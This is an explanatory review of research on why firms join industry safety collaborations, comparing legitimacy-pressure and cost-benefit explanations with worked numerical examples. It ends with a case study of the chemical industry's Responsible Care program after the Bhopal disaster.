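# Whether legitimacy pressure or cost-benefit calculation leads firms to join safety collaborations

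## The two explanations and the terms they use

A safety collaboration is a voluntary body or agreement in which several firms set standards, evaluate one another or share information about incidents. Such collaborations exist in chemicals, nuclear power, clothing, artificial intelligence and other industries. Many members compete for the same customers, yet they pay dues to an organization that may record faults in their plants or products, share the findings with other members and press for expensive repairs. Some firms join at the founding, others wait for an accident or a threat of legislation, and some never join. Firms that could have joined but did not are eligible non-joiners, and any explanation of why firms join has to fit them too.

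Research on business offers two main explanations for why firms join safety collaborations. The first, mostly from sociology, is that firms join so that regulators, peers and the public will see them as acceptable. The second, mostly from economics, is that they join when they expect membership to leave them better off.

### What membership costs

Some collaborations write standards, such as the chemical industry's codes of practice. Others evaluate their members, as nuclear utilities do when they send experienced staff to inspect one another's plants. Others collect and circulate incident reports, which might describe the traces of a cyberattack on one company's network so that other companies can look for them on their own. One body may do all three.

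Dues are the simplest cost of joining. A firm that accepts a standard must also bring its sites up to it, and for an old plant this can cost far more than the dues. If an evaluation describes a hazard in writing, the document may reach a journalist, a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer, and the lawyer can use it to argue that the firm knew of the danger and did nothing. Incident reports can reveal how a process works or which customers were harmed. Antitrust law also limits what competitors may agree on or tell each other.

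Safety collaborations vary greatly in what they require of members. A firm that signs a loosely worded code without inspections commits to little beyond paying dues, so it needs only a weak reason to sign. It needs a stronger reason to join a body that inspects its members.

### Joining to be accepted

Legitimacy is the general perception that an organization's conduct is proper and acceptable by the norms of those around it, a definition that follows the sociologist Mark Suchman's from 1995. Legitimacy therefore depends on observers' perceptions, which a firm can influence but not control. Thaler et al. (2026), in *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy*, describe a growing line of research that traces legitimacy to the perceptions of individual evaluators, who combine their own judgments with those of the people around them.

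In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed the institutional explanation, that organizations adopt much of their formal structure because society expects it. Societies develop shared beliefs about what a proper organization contains, which Meyer and Rowan call rationalized myths. Organizations that adopt the expected departments, rules and programs gain support and survive more easily, whether or not these do any good. Earlier theorists had assumed that firms create such structures to coordinate work, but many studies found that staff ignored rules and inspections checked very little. Safety is one of Meyer and Rowan's examples. Once law, unions and public opinion treated safety as a recognized field with its own professionals, organizations set up safety departments and programs. A No Smoking sign also protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence, even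 if nobody enforces it.

Outsiders' expectations often interfere with an organization's work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations handle this conflict by decoupling, which means keeping the expected structure for show while daily practice proceeds independently of it. Decoupling lasts only while nobody looks closely, so they also expect such organizations to minimize inspection and evaluation. In a safety collaboration, the result is symbolic participation, meaning that a firm joins without changing its conduct to match. If its conduct does change to match, its participation is substantive. Meyer and Rowan do not treat decoupling as fraud, however. In their account, people who have publicly committed themselves to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things run, so a membership that began as a gesture may still lead to some change.

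Bowen (2017), in *Marking Their Own Homework*, a review of research on industry self-regulation, gives an example of how small the change can be. Microsoft promised in 2009 to cut its relative carbon emissions by 30 percent by 2012. Its cloud computing business was pushing emissions up, and the company saw that it would miss the target. It instead adopted a carbon-neutral certificate, under a scheme that let firms make all their reductions by buying offsets.

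In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that coercive, normative and mimetic processes make organizations in the same field grow alike. In this report, legitimacy pressure covers all three. It means pressure to conform that comes from regulators and critics (coercive), professional norms (normative) or what peers do (mimetic).

Coercive pressure comes from the state or from anyone else the organization depends on, such as a manufacturer that buys only from suppliers with an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) certificate. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people who trained in the same way carry the same idea of good practice from employer to employer. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) cites a study that found that this pressure influenced large American firms' choice of accounting standards.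 Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who cannot tell what will work copy firms that seem successful. A study in the same review followed a leading bank as it looked for practices to imitate and found that it chose those of highly prestigious firms and of firms from which it had hired executives.

The theory is widely used, but tests of it have been inconsistent. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that after three decades it is still hard to say how well the evidence supports the claim that organizations grow alike, because researchers never agreed on what should become similar or how to measure it. One study of British public bodies found high similarity when it measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less when it measured convergence on a common practice. American colleges became less alike in the programs they offered. The narrower finding that particular practices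 spread through these pressures has held up better, and joining a safety collaboration is a practice of that sort.

Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy by the grounds on which an audience grants it. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's own interest, as when a retailer approves of a supplier's membership because it spares the retailer trouble. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgment that the conduct is right. Observers may base that judgment on results, such as fewer injuries, on procedures, such as outside audits, or on a feeling that the body looks like the right one for the job. The US Green Building Council benefits from such a feeling because people often mistake it for a government agency, although builders, consultants and property developers founded it. Cognitive legitimacy exists where people take an arrangement so much for granted that they no longer judge it. Bowen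 leaves this kind out of her analysis because she considers industry's part in governing itself still too contested to be taken for granted.

### Joining because it pays

Cost-benefit calculation means joining because the firm expects its own gains, not the industry's, to exceed its own costs. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, showed that firms will not necessarily set up a safety body that would benefit their whole industry, even if every firm is rational and all of them agree on the goal.

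His argument depends on the collective benefit, which every firm in the industry receives whether or not it joins. Suppose a safety body would cost $10 million a year and bring an industry of 20 equal firms $100 million a year in recovered public trust. If all of them paid, each would contribute $500,000 and gain $5 million. But a firm that stays out would still gain its $5 million and save its dues, and its absence would hardly affect whether the body succeeds. Enjoying the collective benefit while others pay for it is called free riding. If every firm reasons this way, none will join and the body won't exist.

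The result changes when firms differ in size. Write *V* for the gain to the whole industry, *C* for the total cost and *F* for one firm's share of the gain. That firm is better off paying the whole cost itself if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, which means *F* must be greater than *C*/*V*. With the figures above, *C*/*V* is one tenth. A firm with a fifth of the industry's gain would receive $20 million for its $10 million and would go ahead alone, while a firm with a twentieth would not. Olson calls a group with at least one member who would pay alone "privileged". In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains enough to act alone, but the members are few enough to notice who is paying, and the group may or may not obtain the benefit. In a "latent" group, the largest kind, no member notices whether another contributes, and the collective benefit by itself gives nobody a reason to pay.

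Because the large member is willing to pay, small firms can leave the cost to it, a pattern Olson describes as the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The large firm cannot easily threaten to stop paying, since it would suffer most if it did. The industry also gets less safety work than would serve it best. A firm that receives a fifth of the gain stops adding inspectors once the last dollar it spends brings the industry five dollars, because only one of the five comes back to it. The industry as a whole would do better if spending continued until the last dollar brought in just one.

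Large groups do organize, and Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, which restates the theory, attributes this to selective incentives that reward those who contribute or punish those who do not. For example, American farm organizations recruit most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurance companies pay to farmers. Medical associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. A member-only benefit is a gain that only members receive.

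Club theory builds on the same idea. A club good is something that members can share without using it up and can keep outsiders from using. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash applied the concept to voluntary environmental programs, which they call green clubs. Member firms do more than the law requires and in return may use the club's name. For example, firms certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, can show customers and officials a certificate that uncertified competitors lack. The name keeps its value only if the club can stop members from taking credit without doing the required work.

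Economists discussing industry self-regulation regularly cite two further gains, both largely collective. A reputation commons is a reputation shared by an industry because outsiders cannot tell its firms apart. For example, environmental campaigners cannot tell from a plank whether the logging behind it did damage, so one careless company can bring suspicion on the whole timber industry. Much of the evidence that such commons exist comes from the chemical industry. Pre-emption means acting voluntarily to prevent, delay or soften regulation. In 1999, companies working through the Better Business Bureau, an American business association, introduced a privacy seal for websites called BBBOnline. Bowen describes it as an attempt to pre-empt and shape new laws on internet privacy.

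By Olson's logic, pre-empting a law is not a sufficient reason to join, though it is often treated as one. If the law never passes, firms that stayed out benefit just as much as those that joined. The calculation favors joining only if a firm is so large that its share of the benefit covers its costs, if the effort would visibly fail without it, or if members get a benefit that others don't. Helping to write the standard may be such a benefit, since governments sometimes adopt an industry's own rules as law.

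### Conviction

Some people in some firms want to join because they think the work is right, and neither explanation accounts well for this motive. Olson concedes that a group of altruists might act in its common interest, but he considers this possibility usually of no practical importance and says his theory is not particularly useful for charities and religious bodies. Institutional theory comes closer, because normative pressure can include a sense of moral duty. But a firm that believes it is doing right, rather than only wanting others to think so, would accept the costs of joining even if no outsider ever learned of its membership.

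The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests, may be an example of firms acting from conviction. By Bowen's account, socially concerned retailers started it, while the American forestry industry resisted its stricter rules and launched a milder program of its own. But the retailers also had to worry about campaigners, so prudence would have led them to the same decision. Conviction is usually hard to distinguish from prudence for this reason. It also tends to belong to particular people within a firm. A safety engineer may argue for membership out of belief, while the general counsel may be weighing the risk of lawsuits and the chief executive may not want to be the only one who hasn't signed.

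### How management scholars divide the field

Bowen sorts the research on why firms take part in self-regulation into three schools. The strategic school, which is closest to cost-benefit calculation, treats taking part as a solution to a business problem. The institutional school treats it as a way to meet outside requirements and norms. The critical school, which has no counterpart in the two explanations above, treats it as a way for large companies to use their power to keep control over an issue and how people talk about it. All three schools recognize the same four gains to members but describe them differently.

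| Gain to the member | Strategic school | Institutional school | Critical school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over how to respond to an issue | Meets expectations flexibly and at lower cost | Keeps some freedom to act under outside pressure | Secures control of rhetoric and resources |
| Reputation | Signals quality or good conduct | Shows that the firm does what others expect | Displays prestige and status |
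| Benefits that grow with the number or standing of members | Protects a shared reputation; provides a club good | Institutions shape what firms do together | High-status members set the norms |
| Learning | Builds a skill that is valuable in competition | Firms copy peers and absorb shared norms | Spreads a shared way of talking |

Reputation appears under every heading and is where the two explanations are hardest to tell apart. Meyer and Rowan themselves insist that a lack of legitimacy costs money, through higher insurance premiums and legal liabilities, and that in the extreme case the state may close the building. A firm that joins a safety body to hold down its premiums is both responding to a norm and calculating costs, so saying that it "cares about its reputation" does not show which explanation applies. The explanations disagree about firms that would lose more than they gain by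 joining, or that never made the calculation, because only legitimacy pressure, of the two, can lead these firms to join.

The event that prompted a collaboration also doesn't reveal the motive behind it. The Journal of Management Studies' *Why Do Rival Firms Join Forces?*, a summary of a research review, divides the triggers of joint action into institutional ones, such as regulatory pressure, activism or an absence of clear rules, and market ones, such as competition and technological disruption. The division helps describe how collaborations begin, but a firm may respond to an institutional trigger, such as a threatened law, by weighing costs and benefits. Managers facing a market trigger, such as a disruptive technology, may be so unsure what to do that they copy the leading firm.

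## What each explanation predicts and how to test it

A test needs situations in which the two explanations predict different behavior, because neither the event that prompts a firm to join nor its talk of reputation reveals its motive. Cost-benefit calculation is easier to derive predictions from, because anyone who knows a firm's gains and costs can work out whether it should join. Legitimacy pressure predicts that joining will be common among firms whose regulators, professional staff or peers expect it, but not how large a gain or cost would change a particular firm's decision.

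### A constructed example

In this imaginary example, ten equal firms make a hazardous product, and each bears a tenth of the industry's losses from accidents and the public distrust that follows. Joining a safety collaboration costs a firm 5 (say, in millions of dollars), mostly for plant improvements, and each firm that joins cuts the whole industry's losses by 8. A firm's own membership therefore saves it only 0.8, so by Olson's logic all ten stay out, although each would save 8 for its 5 if all joined.

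Now suppose that one firm bears 70 percent of the losses, like the large member in Olson's argument. Joining saves it 5.6, so it joins even if nobody else does. The other nine firms split the remaining 30 percent. Each would save only about 0.27 by joining, so they leave the cost to the large firm. If firms decide by weighing costs and benefits, those with the most to lose should join first, and small firms should be common among the eligible firms that don't join.

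A member-only benefit changes this. If an insurer offers members a discount worth 4.5 in the example with ten equal firms, each firm gains 5.3 from joining (the discount plus its 0.8) at a cost of 5, so all ten join. But even a small cut in the discount, to 4, would reduce that gain to 4.8, and all ten would leave, although together they would give up a reduction of 80 in their losses.

Now suppose that outsiders cannot check whether members keep their promises, so a firm can join on paper by paying dues of 1 and leaving its plants as they are. It gives up the 0.8 but keeps the discount, and comes out 3.5 ahead, while a firm that improves its plants comes out only 0.3 ahead. Every firm therefore chooses symbolic participation, and the industry's losses don't fall at all. Each firm ends up with 3.5, when it would have had 7.5 if all ten had made the improvements. The insurer will probably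 withdraw the discount once it notices that members have as many accidents as before.

Inspections work only if they catch enough paper members. If a paper member that is caught loses the discount but still pays its dues, improving its plants pays better only when the chance of getting caught is above about 71 percent. A collaboration that visits a few plants a year and warns them in advance would fall far short of that. It would need fewer inspections if it also fined the firms it caught, but heavy fines may keep firms from joining, since membership is voluntary.

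Legitimacy pressure could lead firms to join in the first version of the example, where there is no discount. If regulators, safety engineers and competitors all regard membership as what a responsible firm does, the ten firms may join even though each loses 4.2 by joining, a figure they may never have worked out. It could also lead to symbolic participation, since people who expect a firm to be a member may not ask what it does in its plants. Both explanations therefore allow for members who change nothing, so finding such members does not show which one is correct.

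### Acting before a law passes

The example leaves out the government, but the threat of a law can change a firm's costs and benefits. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out the standard economic model of pre-emption. It borrows from theories of how an established company keeps a competitor out of its market, for instance by building so much capacity that a newcomer would lose money. In the model, the newcomers are consumers who want less pollution, and they "enter" politics by organizing and pushing for a law, which takes time and money. Firms can deter them by voluntarily cleaning up enough that a law would add too little to be worth a campaign. Unlike the established company's tactics, this leaves the potential entrants better off.

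Suppose, again with imaginary figures, that a campaign for a law would cost consumers 10. The law would bring them a cleanup that they value at 30, and it would cost the industry 40, including what firms would spend fighting it. If firms do nothing, consumers gain 20 by campaigning, so the threat is credible. But if firms voluntarily provide a cleanup that consumers value at 21, a law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost. If the voluntary cleanup costs the industry 25, the industry saves 15.

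The saving depends on how hard it is for consumers to organize. If a campaign cost 35, consumers would never start one, and firms would have nothing to pre-empt. If it cost only 1, firms would have to provide nearly everything the law would require, and pre-emption would save them little beyond the cost of the political fight. Firms have the strongest reason to act early when a law is likely enough to worry about but campaigning for it would still be a burden for consumers.

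Firms gain more than a weaker standard from voluntary action. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003), Thomas Lyon, one of the model's three creators, adds that it spares them the expense of the political process and lets them choose their own technology, whereas laws are often inflexible and fail to get results at the lowest cost. He also thinks voluntary action is unlikely to harm the public, because if it disappoints, activists can still campaign with the resources they saved. That seems right when activists can tell whether the effort has disappointed, but with a safety collaboration they often can't, because the members hold the inspection reports.

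Maxwell and his co-authors tested their model on toxic chemical releases in the United States, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Where the threat increased, firms reduced their releases. This supports the idea that firms respond to the threat of regulation before a law exists. It is weaker evidence that the threat leads firms to join collaborations, since a firm can reduce its releases on its own.

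The model also assumes that voluntary action weakens the demand for laws. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. All three groups were less inclined to seek much stricter regulation after learning of a modest voluntary environmental program. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

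That last result affects free riding because it makes each firm's decision matter more. Suppose a law would cost each of the ten equal firms 12, again without the discount, and only a collaboration of all ten can prevent it. A firm that expects the other nine to join will join too, since it pays 5 to avoid a loss of 12. If it expects even one to stay out, it will keep its money. Either all ten join or none does, and a trade association can get all ten to join by convincing each firm that the others will. If eight members are enough to stop the law, however, two firms can safely stay out once the other eight have joined, and every firm would like to be one of those two. Cost-benefit calculation therefore predicts nearly complete membership where critics insist on it, and some free riders where they don't.

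A researcher who claims that firms joined to pre-empt a law has to show that the law was likely. Lyon observes that industry self-regulation tends to appear under a strong regulatory threat, while voluntary programs run by the American government tend to appear when there is no such threat, because political resistance to anything stronger is too great. The Clinton administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993 but had given up on them by June, and its climate plan later that year relied on subsidies and voluntary programs. By then there was no energy tax left for firms to prevent, but those that took part in the programs received free case studies and subsidized consulting, which are ordinary member-only benefits.

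Some firms volunteer because they want a law. DuPont was the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and its profit margins were low. In 1988, a year after the Montreal Protocol called for production to fall by half, DuPont offered to stop making CFCs entirely by 1999. In Lyon's account, this showed regulators that substitutes were affordable, and by June 1990 governments had amended the protocol to end production by 2000. DuPont had a substantial lead in substitutes and benefited more than any other company. A firm that moves before its competitors may therefore be trying to bring about regulation, and it would have less reason to act through a body that includes those competitors.

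### Early and late adopters

Sociologists have tried to separate the motives by looking at when organizations adopt a practice. Early adopters should have a problem to solve, while late adopters should be conforming to what has become normal. The idea comes from Tolbert and Zucker's (1983) study of American cities, *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*. Early in the twentieth century, politicians in most cities gave municipal jobs to their supporters. Civil service reform replaced this with competitive examinations and protected employees from being fired for political reasons.

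Tolbert and Zucker followed 167 cities between 1880 and 1935. In the few states that required civil service reform, cities adopted it quickly. Elsewhere it spread slowly, and at first a city's characteristics, such as its size and immigrant population, helped predict whether it would adopt reform, but later they did not. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters were dealing with their own problems, while later ones adopted reform because people had come to see civil service as the proper way to run a city.

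The conclusion about late adopters rests on the absence of a correlation, which could have other causes. For example, the practice may have become cheaper. In the example with one large firm and nine small ones, the small firms stay out because joining costs 5 and would bring each of them a benefit of about 0.27. If the early member's experience brought the cost down to 0.2, all nine would join. Size would no longer predict who joins, even though every firm had weighed the cost against the benefit.

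*Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* (Ruhil, 2003) analyzed the adoption of civil service reform in 252 cities from 1900 to 1940. It found that when and where cities adopted reform depended largely on local and state conditions, including a city's size, its share of foreign-born residents, the length of politicians' terms and whether the state had its own merit system. This fits poorly with the idea that reform became a norm that cities eventually followed regardless of their circumstances, although a state's merit system may itself have shaped what cities considered proper.

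Late adopters of civil service reform may also have had practical reasons. Aneja and Xu (2023) studied post offices in more than 2,300 cities between 1875 and 1905, as the federal government extended its own reform, the Pendleton Act, to more of them. Delivery errors fell and productivity rose, especially in election years, when the reform kept politicians from replacing as many staff. Research on the same act published by the Cato Institute found only a limited effect on cost-effectiveness, even after 20 years. A mayor in 1920 could reasonably have expected reform to improve service, or to do very little, and it is hard to say that he adopted it for appearance's sake without knowing which he expected.

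A stronger version of the timing test measures what organizations adopted and what happened to them afterwards. *Customization or conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) combined survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to study total quality management (TQM), a set of practices for reducing errors and improving performance. A hospital could adapt TQM to its own needs or copy the standard version that other hospitals were using, and the study measured how closely each one had kept to the standard.

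Hospitals that adopted TQM early tended to customize their programs and became more efficient. Later adopters conformed, which gained them legitimacy but was associated with lower efficiency. Late adopters conformed more closely if many of their alliance partners had already adopted TQM. Among early adopters, having such partners was associated with more customization, presumably because hospitals were still sharing their experience of what worked.

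This is better evidence than the civil service study, because *Customization Or Conformity?* measures legitimacy instead of inferring it from a missing correlation. A hospital that accepts lower efficiency in return for approval also closely resembles the organizations Meyer and Rowan described. But the late adopters may have differed from the start. A badly run hospital might adopt late, and might copy the standard program because nobody there could design a better one. Approval may also have brought in money that a measure of efficiency would miss.

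Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, returned to TQM in American hospitals and challenged the division itself. They found that the wish to perform better and the wish to look better went together as motives for adoption. Early adopters saw an opportunity to gain in both performance and reputation, while later adopters were more concerned about falling behind in both. If this is right, the date on which a firm joined is some evidence of whether it was hopeful or worried, but little evidence of whether it cared more about performance or approval.

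Researchers disagree about when legitimacy pressure is strongest. Delmas and Toffel (2008) chose to study ISO 14001 and government voluntary programs because these practices were not yet established. The law did not require them, experts disagreed about whether they worked, and firms in the same industry made different choices. Citing earlier work, Delmas and Toffel expect institutional pressure to have the most influence in such uncertain periods, contrary to the assumption behind the timing test. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found the same pattern among electric utilities, where early joiners had faced more political pressure than late ones.

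Their paper also makes a point that applies to any safety collaboration. A firm that only wants better performance can often adopt the same measures, such as replacing a corroded valve or training its operators, without joining. So even if early joiners improve the most, something else must explain why they joined. They may have wanted information that only members receive, or to be seen making the effort.

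Timing is particularly hard to interpret when a collaboration begins after a disaster. The founding firms join while journalists and legislators are watching the industry most closely, so they face strong legitimacy pressure and a strong threat of regulation at the same time. A firm that joins ten years later may be conforming, or it may have waited until others had paid to develop the standards.

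### Asking managers

Another approach is to ask the people who made the decision. Bansal and Roth did this in *Why Companies Go Green* (2000), interviewing people at 53 firms in Britain and Japan, and also used documents and observation. They studied environmental measures in general rather than collaborations, and found three motives: competitiveness, legitimation and ecological responsibility. These correspond fairly closely to cost-benefit calculation, legitimacy pressure and conviction.

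Different motives went with different actions. Firms that wanted to be more competitive looked for savings on energy and waste or for products they could sell as green. Those concerned with legitimation complied with regulations, set up environmental committees and audits, and watched similar firms to avoid doing less than they did. Firms motivated by ecological responsibility took steps such as making donations and using recycled office paper, often with little publicity. Many firms had more than one motive. Legitimation was more prominent where firms in an industry were closely connected, as competitors in a safety collaboration usually are.

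Bansal and Roth's evidence makes it hard to argue that all firms act from a single motive. Interviews are less useful for determining why a particular firm joined. A manager who joined to keep regulators away has good reason to cite values in an interview, and one who joined out of conviction may have learned to talk to colleagues about returns. After a few years, managers may also sincerely remember the official justification as their own reason.

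Interview answers may also depend on which manager is interviewed. Delmas and Toffel expect legal departments to favor cooperative relationships with regulators because compliance is their job, so a company's lawyer may say a decision was about regulators when the marketing department remembers it as being about customers. Zbaracki (1998), in *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management*, used in-depth interviews in several organizations to compare how people talked about TQM with what they did. Managers had taken up success stories from elsewhere and gave similarly favorable accounts of their own experience. A researcher who recorded only those accounts would have concluded that TQM spread because it worked.

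Board minutes and internal emails from the time of the decision are better evidence than later interviews, because their writers were trying to persuade colleagues rather than a researcher. But these records are rarely public, and their writers may have had a future lawsuit in mind.

### A good name is worth money

The main difficulty, which better data would not remove, is that approval has a cash value, as Meyer and Rowan's point about insurance premiums showed. In the constructed example, if customers distrusted non-members and took away business worth 4.5 from each, the same ten firms would join as with the insurer's discount.

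The problem is most obvious with visibility. Studies of voluntary programs often find that large, well-known firms are more likely to join, or join sooner. Delmas and Montes-Sancho count visibility among the institutional pressures on a firm, since more people watch a well-known company and expect things of it. Lyon describes the good publicity that a government program gives its participants as a modest subsidy. By that reasoning, a well-known firm joins because it has more customers to impress, which makes publicity worth more to it. Either explanation could also fit the clothing importers that joined safety agreements in Bangladesh. A third possibility is that a large firm joins because it bears more of the industry's losses, like the firm with 70 percent of them.

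The evidence on toxic releases has this problem too. Maxwell and his co-authors use membership in conservation groups to measure how likely a costly law is. But membership could just as well measure how strongly local people disapprove of pollution, in which case firms may have reduced their releases to meet a local norm.

Researchers can test the two explanations by asking how firms respond when the dues or benefits of membership change. A firm that calculates should reconsider if dues double or an important customer stops caring about membership. A firm that belongs simply because companies like it do may not notice until the change is large. This test is more useful than defining every gain from approval as a benefit. Under that definition, cost-benefit calculation explains nearly everything, but only because it includes the legitimacy explanation, and it predicts little because a researcher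 can always suppose that a firm valued its reputation highly enough to join.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Four kinds of observation could help to tell the explanations apart.

| Situation | If firms calculate | If firms respond to legitimacy pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Joining brings a firm no private gain | It stays out | It joins if people around it expect it to |
| Peers join, but the firm's own gains and costs stay the same | It does not change its decision | It follows, especially if it admires those peers |
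| Nobody can check what members do | It skips any measure that does not pay for itself | It skips them too if it only needs to look right, but may keep those that its professional staff believe in |
| The benefits of membership end | It leaves | It stays for as long as others expect membership |

The most direct evidence for legitimacy pressure would be firms joining without private gain, but researchers would have to show that there was no gain. The best firms to study are those with little to gain from approval, such as a supplier without a consumer brand in an industry that no legislature is considering regulating. Researchers should also list the possible gains before looking at who joined, because it is easy to think of another one afterwards.

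The opposite case, in which firms turn down a gain, counts against simple cost-benefit calculation. Lyon describes a project in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at its plant in Midland, Michigan, by 37 percent, saving the company $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to join similar projects, and none accepted. Perhaps they didn't believe they would save as much, or didn't want an environmental group looking through their plants. These would be real costs, but most of the firms may never have calculated the costs and benefits.

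A researcher could test for imitation by comparing firms that have the same size, accident record, customers and regulators but different connections. If a firm is more likely to join after its executives' former employer has joined, payoffs are a poor explanation, because the connection does not affect them. The leading bank in Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review chose which practices to copy through connections of this kind. Finding that firms join after their competitors do is much weaker evidence of imitation. Competitors face the same threats at the same time, and each new member makes the remaining outsiders more conspicuous, which increases the disadvantages of staying out. Copying can also be a sensible way to save effort if the firm that joined first studied the question carefully.

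A firm that calculates and a firm that only wants approval would both cut corners where nobody can check, so unobserved conduct does not clearly separate the two explanations. It can show whether members have some reason to act that does not depend on an audience. If members keep up expensive precautions where no inspector, customer or journalist could find out, then either the precautions save them money or somebody in the firm believes in them. That belief may come from professional training, which is a form of legitimacy pressure, or from personal conviction. To study unobserved conduct, researchers depend on records that come to light later or on a change in the rules. If injuries fall sharply when a collaboration begins inspections, its members had probably not been doing all they could before.

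Exit is easier to observe, as membership lists are often public, but it needs careful interpretation because many of the costs come at the beginning. Suppose a firm spends 5 to join, with 4 going to rebuilding a plant and 1 to dues. Once it has rebuilt the plant, it can't get the 4 back, so any member-only benefit above 1 is enough to keep it in. A member that stays after most of the benefits have gone may therefore still be weighing costs against benefits. Leaving can also attract attention that never joining would not, since a journalist may ask why a company has quit a safety body. The most informative cases are those in which membership remains expensive every year, the threat or benefit that justified it has clearly ended, and a firm could leave without attracting attention.

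## Chemical makers and Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental program, offers unusually good evidence on why firms join. Chemical plants must report toxic emissions and serious accidents to the government, so researchers can compare members with firms that stayed out.

### A disaster at one company

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) reports that the leak killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more. It was the deadliest industrial accident on record. Another leak followed at the company's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia.

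King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favorable public opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, while unfavorable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. The industry's own polls showed that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

Executives quickly saw that the Bhopal accident affected the whole chemical industry. "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue," said Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman. Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, later recalled realizing that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from somebody else's accident. Insurers also stopped distinguishing between firms. One broker told a trade magazine that Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no" to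 anything involving chemicals, including operations that did not endanger the public.

The companies acted through their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council. A handful of sulfuric acid producers had founded it in 1872 to protect members from harmful regulation. In October 1989 its members ratified Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

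The program consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all. The codes covered pollution, process safety, employee health, distribution, customers' handling of products, and relations with nearby towns. They specified what firms had to set up but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required ongoing reductions in waste of no particular size. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met it by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices.

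Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, whereas nuclear utilities were already inspecting one another's plants. A member of the association's board described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to revoke the membership of companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody for this in the program's first decade.

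The association designed the program under a real threat of regulation. Coglianese and Nash (2006) note in *Management-Based Strategies* that its representatives were meeting around the time Congress was considering amendments to the Clean Air Act. The accident rules that Congress passed had much in common with the program. The association also said openly that it wanted to avoid regulation. According to Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, it argued that industry could reduce pollution at lower cost than government could.

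U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Irresponsible Care* attributes Responsible Care to a wish to deflect criticism of the industry's record. Michael Givel, using previously confidential documents from the association, similarly concluded that the program was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. These documents show what the association wanted, but a member firm may have had its own reasons for taking part.

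Congress passed the accident rules anyway. If firms had belonged only to prevent that law, they should have started to leave, but King and Lenox counted 130 participating firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado cite an estimate that laws covered 13 percent of the program's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002. Members may still have hoped to prevent stricter laws, but pre-emption became a weaker reason to belong each time the government required something the codes already covered.

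### Who belonged

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms and their 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. Fewer than one firm in ten took part in Responsible Care, but the participants were large and owned about a third of the facilities. Nearly all the other firms could have joined but did not.

The emissions data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of what individual plants release. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. To measure how well known a firm was, they asked business students at New York University whether they recognized its name or brands.

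In 1990, Responsible Care members tended to be larger and better known than other firms and to do more of their business in chemicals. King and Lenox had expected all three patterns, because such firms depend most on the industry's reputation. General Electric, by contrast, made a lot of chemicals, but few people thought of it as a chemical company, so a chemical scandal would have hurt it less. These results fit cost-benefit calculation, but the finding that members were better known fits legitimacy pressure just as well, as it does in other voluntary programs.

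Members also tended to pollute more. They operated in dirtier parts of the industry, and their plants were dirtier than others of the same size in the same line of business. King and Lenox suggest that such firms had more to learn from other members and needed more protection if something went wrong. A company accused of negligence could point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Alternatively, members may only have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

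Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also large, focused on chemicals and relatively dirty, but being well known no longer clearly affected whether a firm joined. The estimated effect of visibility was about a fifth as large as it was for the 1990 members. If visibility stands for outside pressure, this is the reverse of what the theory of early and late adopters predicts. The evidence is weak because few firms joined in those years and many of the well-known ones were already members.

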